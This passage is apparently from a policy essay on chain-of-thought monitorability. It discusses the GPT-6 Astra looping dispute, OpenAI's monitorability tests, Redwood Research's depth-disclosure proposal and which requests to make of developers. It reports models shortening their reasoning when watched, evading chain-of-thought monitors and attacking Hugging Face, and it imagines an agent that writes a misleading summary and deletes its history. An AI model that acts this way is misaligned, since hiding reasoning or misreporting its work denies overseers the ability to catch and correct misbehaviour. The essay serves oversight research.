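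Testing whether answers depend on the text would also take fairly little compute. If a developer took 500 problems, altered the reasoning for each in four ways, and generated eight continuations of 10,000 tokens from each altered version, the total would be 160 million tokens. Delethink's training run, which was small by the standards of large companies, made about a million attempts at problems. If those also averaged 10,000 tokens, the test would generate less than 2% as much text.

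Monitoring a model in everyday use takes far more compute. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, and says in the model's system card (the safety report released with it) that this has a "significant compute cost". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) puts the compute used for OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20%, but doesn't specify 20% of what total.

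### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, an argument over GPT-6 Astra showed how far outside pressure could get. The disputed feature, recurrent depth, is the looping that Geiping and colleagues used. It repeats layers without limiting how much earlier text the model can see, so it isn't a bounded-context design. But the critics were asking a company to keep its model's reasoning readable, and they couldn't inspect the model.

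On 1 September, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was correct, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

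As an example of the practical loss, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that competitors would copy the technique and take it further.

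Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to Sheffield and colleagues. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. A factor of two is small compared with the thousandfold increase possible when a model feeds vectors back at every token. But outsiders could not check the figure, and Pachocki did not specify whether it covered one token or a whole answer.

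Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thought the reaction was overblown. He compared the technique to the one used in Nanbeige 4.2, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice. The model has an effective 44 layers but only needs to store 22, and the second pass nearly doubles the compute. The extra passes add hidden computation before each token, but so does using a larger ordinary model, and a model that reuses layers can still write out its reasoning.

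Raschka's account fits the evidence better than Kahn's claim that a looped model produces natural language only in its final answer, because Astra writes chains of thought, which OpenAI tested at length. Kahn and Raschka also disagree about efficiency. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less compute, while Raschka says that looping saves memory but adds compute. Different baselines may explain some of this disagreement, since a looped model can use more compute than the same layers run once but less than a larger model that performs equally well.

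Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW points out that, well before they disagreed about Astra, he and Greenblatt had both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

### Astra with and without written reasoning

OpenAI's published tests gave the critics a better argument than the report on looping had. OpenAI stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and better able to control its own chain of thought. To measure this control, OpenAI tested how often a model could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review that quotes the system card at length, reports that in chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1%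 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less of Astra's misbehaviour, partly because Astra wrote less. Guan, Wang and colleagues had already found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Astra also sometimes shortened its reasoning when it was misbehaving and knew a monitor was reading. However, Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, said that monitors that saw both reasoning and actions still worked reliably.

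OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside text on another subject, and concluded that the risk might be limited largely to harmful tasks Astra can do without writing anything down. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can also use its chain of thought for the innocent parts of a harmful plan, just as a conspirator can safely write train times in a notebook the police will read. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the text carried forward in a bounded-context design.

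Whether this risk is small depends on how much Astra can do without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon without it at 30 minutes on mathematics problems, meaning Astra solves half the problems that take a person that long. The institute had limited time and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

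*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar result on a wider set of tasks, putting the horizon somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, Astra is years ahead of that prediction.

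If Pachocki's figure is also right, Astra did this with at most about twice GPT-4's depth, so reporting depth alone would have given no warning of the jump.

### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI attributed the fall to Astra's greater intelligence and ruled out the architecture and any training aimed directly at the chain of thought as causes. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that intelligence explains part of the fall but argues that the change was too large for it to explain all of it. Based on Astra's general ability, the paper estimates that its time horizon without written reasoning should have been 5 to 9 minutes, well short of 30. This estimate is a personal judgement, though the published forecasts were also too low.

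Another surprise was that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during training. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that this ability declined as models reasoned for longer and received more post-training, and that it was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time.

Pachocki had said that monitoring could become harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The fuller explanation seems to be in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study he co-advised, which OpenAI published in November. It examines two indirect signs of how hard a model is to monitor: what the model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control its chain of thought. Ability without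 written reasoning improves with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity may help with unwritten reasoning because a lot of human text gives a result without the working. To predict the result, the model has to do some of the working internally.

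draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also found a strong correlation between a model's perplexity before fine-tuning and its later ability without written reasoning. This is awkward for anyone hoping to preserve monitorability, because lowering perplexity is the main aim of a model's early training. No company is likely to give that up.

The November study supports Pachocki's view that much of the problem is unrelated to looping, but it also weakens any general claim that architecture doesn't matter. The study's summary mentions "some architectural changes", but it is unclear whether Astra's is one of them. Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

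OpenAI could isolate the effect of looping by training two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, giving them the same further training, and comparing what each can do without writing out its reasoning. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the cause of Astra's decline will remain unsettled. The decline has continued. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

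The pressure in September led OpenAI to make a quick public statement about depth, when it might otherwise have said nothing. Its effect on the later disclosures is harder to judge, because OpenAI was already publishing research on monitorability. The pressure didn't lead to an independent check of the depth figure.

### Redwood Research's three requests

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) lists that check as its first request. Companies would regularly report how much their architectures allow models to reason or communicate in vectors, using opaque serial depth as the default measure. An outside organisation would verify the reports. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough, so the organisation wouldn't have to see the architecture.

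The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include prototypes used only for research, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it builds a product around it. The company would report figures for its widely used models and also the largest depth among models in real use, so that an average wouldn't hide one very deep model.

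Redwood Research recognises that measuring depth can miss communication between agents, because one agent could pass part of its cache to another with only a small increase in depth. It therefore also wants companies to disclose whether agents share caches or store memories as vectors. For a bounded-context design, the developer would disclose whether the carryover is text, cache or vectors.

The proposal also suggests measuring what models can do without written reasoning and comparing it with their overall ability. Suppose earlier models gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall. A new method that added four points without written reasoning and two overall would stand out, even if the company kept the method secret. After Astra, this comparison looks like the more informative measure, because it would have shown the jump whatever caused it.

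Redwood's second request is for evidence on monitorability. Companies would publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. These reviews would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method significantly increased a near-frontier model's depth. Ideally they would include stress tests, in which researchers try to get a model to misbehave without a monitor noticing. Researchers would repeat the tests with increasing effort, because a model that doesn't try to hide anything when given a simple instruction might still learn to do so with training.

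The third request is that companies publish a policy explaining which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is monitorable, and how they weigh monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much research compute and how many researchers they devote to risky designs, so that outsiders can debate these designs before they reach a product.

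Nothing in the proposal requires companies to keep the reasoning that a context reset removes. A coding agent that compresses its history into a misleading summary and deletes the original would still have a low depth and carry over no vectors. An overseer would need the original history to find out what the summary omitted.

### What developers have agreed to

Korbak and colleagues had made broader recommendations a year earlier. They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and limitations in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. A developer that chose an architecture with unreadable reasoning would explain that decision in the system card.

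OpenAI has made substantial progress on the first two points. It has added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and has released code and data so that other developers can use the tests. Some of the tests depend on private data, so outsiders can't repeat all of them.

OpenAI's commitment on the third point is vague. In Astra's system card, OpenAI writes, "We remain committed to maintaining monitorability." It also warns that further declines like Astra's would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Neither statement sets a level of monitorability below which OpenAI would delay a release. OpenAI released Astra with additional monitoring, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did worse on some tests.

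In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also discussing these considerations in their system cards. Google DeepMind's researchers have contributed the depth measure and published a calculation of DiffusionGemma's depth. These results are useful evidence about existing models, but they are not a promise to keep the next model monitorable.

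The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides another channel. Its signatories, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations, safety measures and external evaluators' findings, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Chains of thought would be a natural addition to those samples, since readers can't tell from inputs and outputs alone how much of its reasoning a model left unwritten.

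OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders more access. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that evaluate or study AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are well chosen but says the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

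### Objections to asking for restraint

A company that gives up an efficient design on its own could lose customers to competitors that keep it. With bounded-context reasoning, a company can mostly avoid choosing between efficiency and readability, because Delethink saves compute while carrying ordinary text. Storing the trace doesn't affect the model. The conflict is more serious for designs that feed vectors back, where even a modest efficiency gain could matter at the scale of a large company.

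Longer written reasoning also costs money. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more compute. A company that chose the smaller model would pay for the extra compute on every request, while competitors that chose the larger one would not.

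Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, therefore urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, telling him it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Sheffield and colleagues' rule for calculating depth could be part of those specifications. A shared standard would remove much of the disadvantage of acting alone only if companies trusted that their competitors were complying, so it would need verification of the kind Redwood proposes.

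One objection to verification is that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Redwood Research concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property. In an ordinary year, competitors would learn little from a depth figure given relative to an open model. But if a company suddenly reported fifty times its previous depth, they would learn that feeding vectors back works at scale, and might copy it. The public would also have the most reason to know at that point. The company could protect part of the secret by giving the exact figure to a verifier and publishing only a broad range.

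OpenAI's own behaviour weakens the complaint. It has published the perplexity of its models over time. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he says in the post Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. The November agreements let evaluators see source code where an assessment needs it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. OpenAI could therefore probably let an evaluator verify a depth figure.

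A company should pay for readable text, even though it may be incomplete, because it can still reveal misbehaviour, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak and colleagues warn that where a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a chain of thought that shows no problems is not strong evidence of safety. The company should therefore rely on other evidence, such as monitoring of actions, before concluding that there are none.

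If Pachocki is right that monitorability is falling because models are getting better at prediction, a ban on looping or vectors won't stop the decline. Limiting architecture would still prevent a further loss, because a model that can do half an hour's work in one pass becomes more worrying if it can also send vectors from one step to the next. His argument also makes regular tests more important, because they can detect a decline from any cause.

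It may also be possible to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. When Anwar and colleagues applied their training for informative reasoning, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses and the models' answers relied more on the chain of thought, but these models had not lost monitorability beforehand. OpenAI is also working on other approaches, including monitors that read activations, but says it is uncertain whether they will be enough.

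Inflexible commitments could prevent some safety improvements. Korbak and colleagues think that some forms of training a model's reasoning directly might make the model much safer while making it only slightly harder to monitor. A company that had promised never to train the chain of thought couldn't use them. This is a reason to ask developers for records and tests first, and to allow exceptions to any restriction on design.

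### Which requests should come first

The first request to developers should be to store the full trace, including the chain of thought, each carryover and the position of every reset, with strict limits on access. This costs very little, requires no change to the model, and lets investigators ask questions later that nobody thought of at the time. Without the full trace, they can't recover the reasons that a summary left out.

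Developers could also be asked to run regular tests with outside review. These take more work than storage, but they can detect a decline whether it comes from architecture, pretraining or reinforcement learning. At a minimum, they should measure what the model can do without writing, how far its answers depend on the text, and how often monitors miss misbehaviour. For models that use context resets, monitors should read the full trace in one test and only the carried text and final chunk in another.

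Text-only carryover ranks third, and should cover chunks, memories, and messages between agents. It has a large benefit because it stops hidden computation from continuing for days or spreading through a group of agents. Developers would give up little by agreeing to it now, while most systems still use text. They will have more to give up if vector designs improve, so companies would agree more easily before they have built products around vectors. An exception could apply where a developer shows in stress tests that people can read the vectors reliably.

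A verified depth report takes little work to produce and can give a warning before training begins, but it covers only architecture and would not have shown the decline in Astra. It should rank just below text-only carryover, which it can help to verify. A published policy takes even less work to write, and its value depends on whether the company specifies which results would make it change its plans.

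A KL penalty is meant to keep a model's reasoning close to ordinary language, but its effect on readability is still unknown. It would be reasonable to ask developers for an experiment that isolates this effect before asking them to adopt the penalty.

Removing the question gives the firmest guarantee that the answer uses only what the text contains. It still ranks last as a general request because it lowers accuracy on some tasks, nobody has trained a model this way on long reasoning, and assistants often need to look back at their instructions. It could still suit short decisions with serious consequences, such as approving a payment, where a person can read the whole text before the model acts on it.
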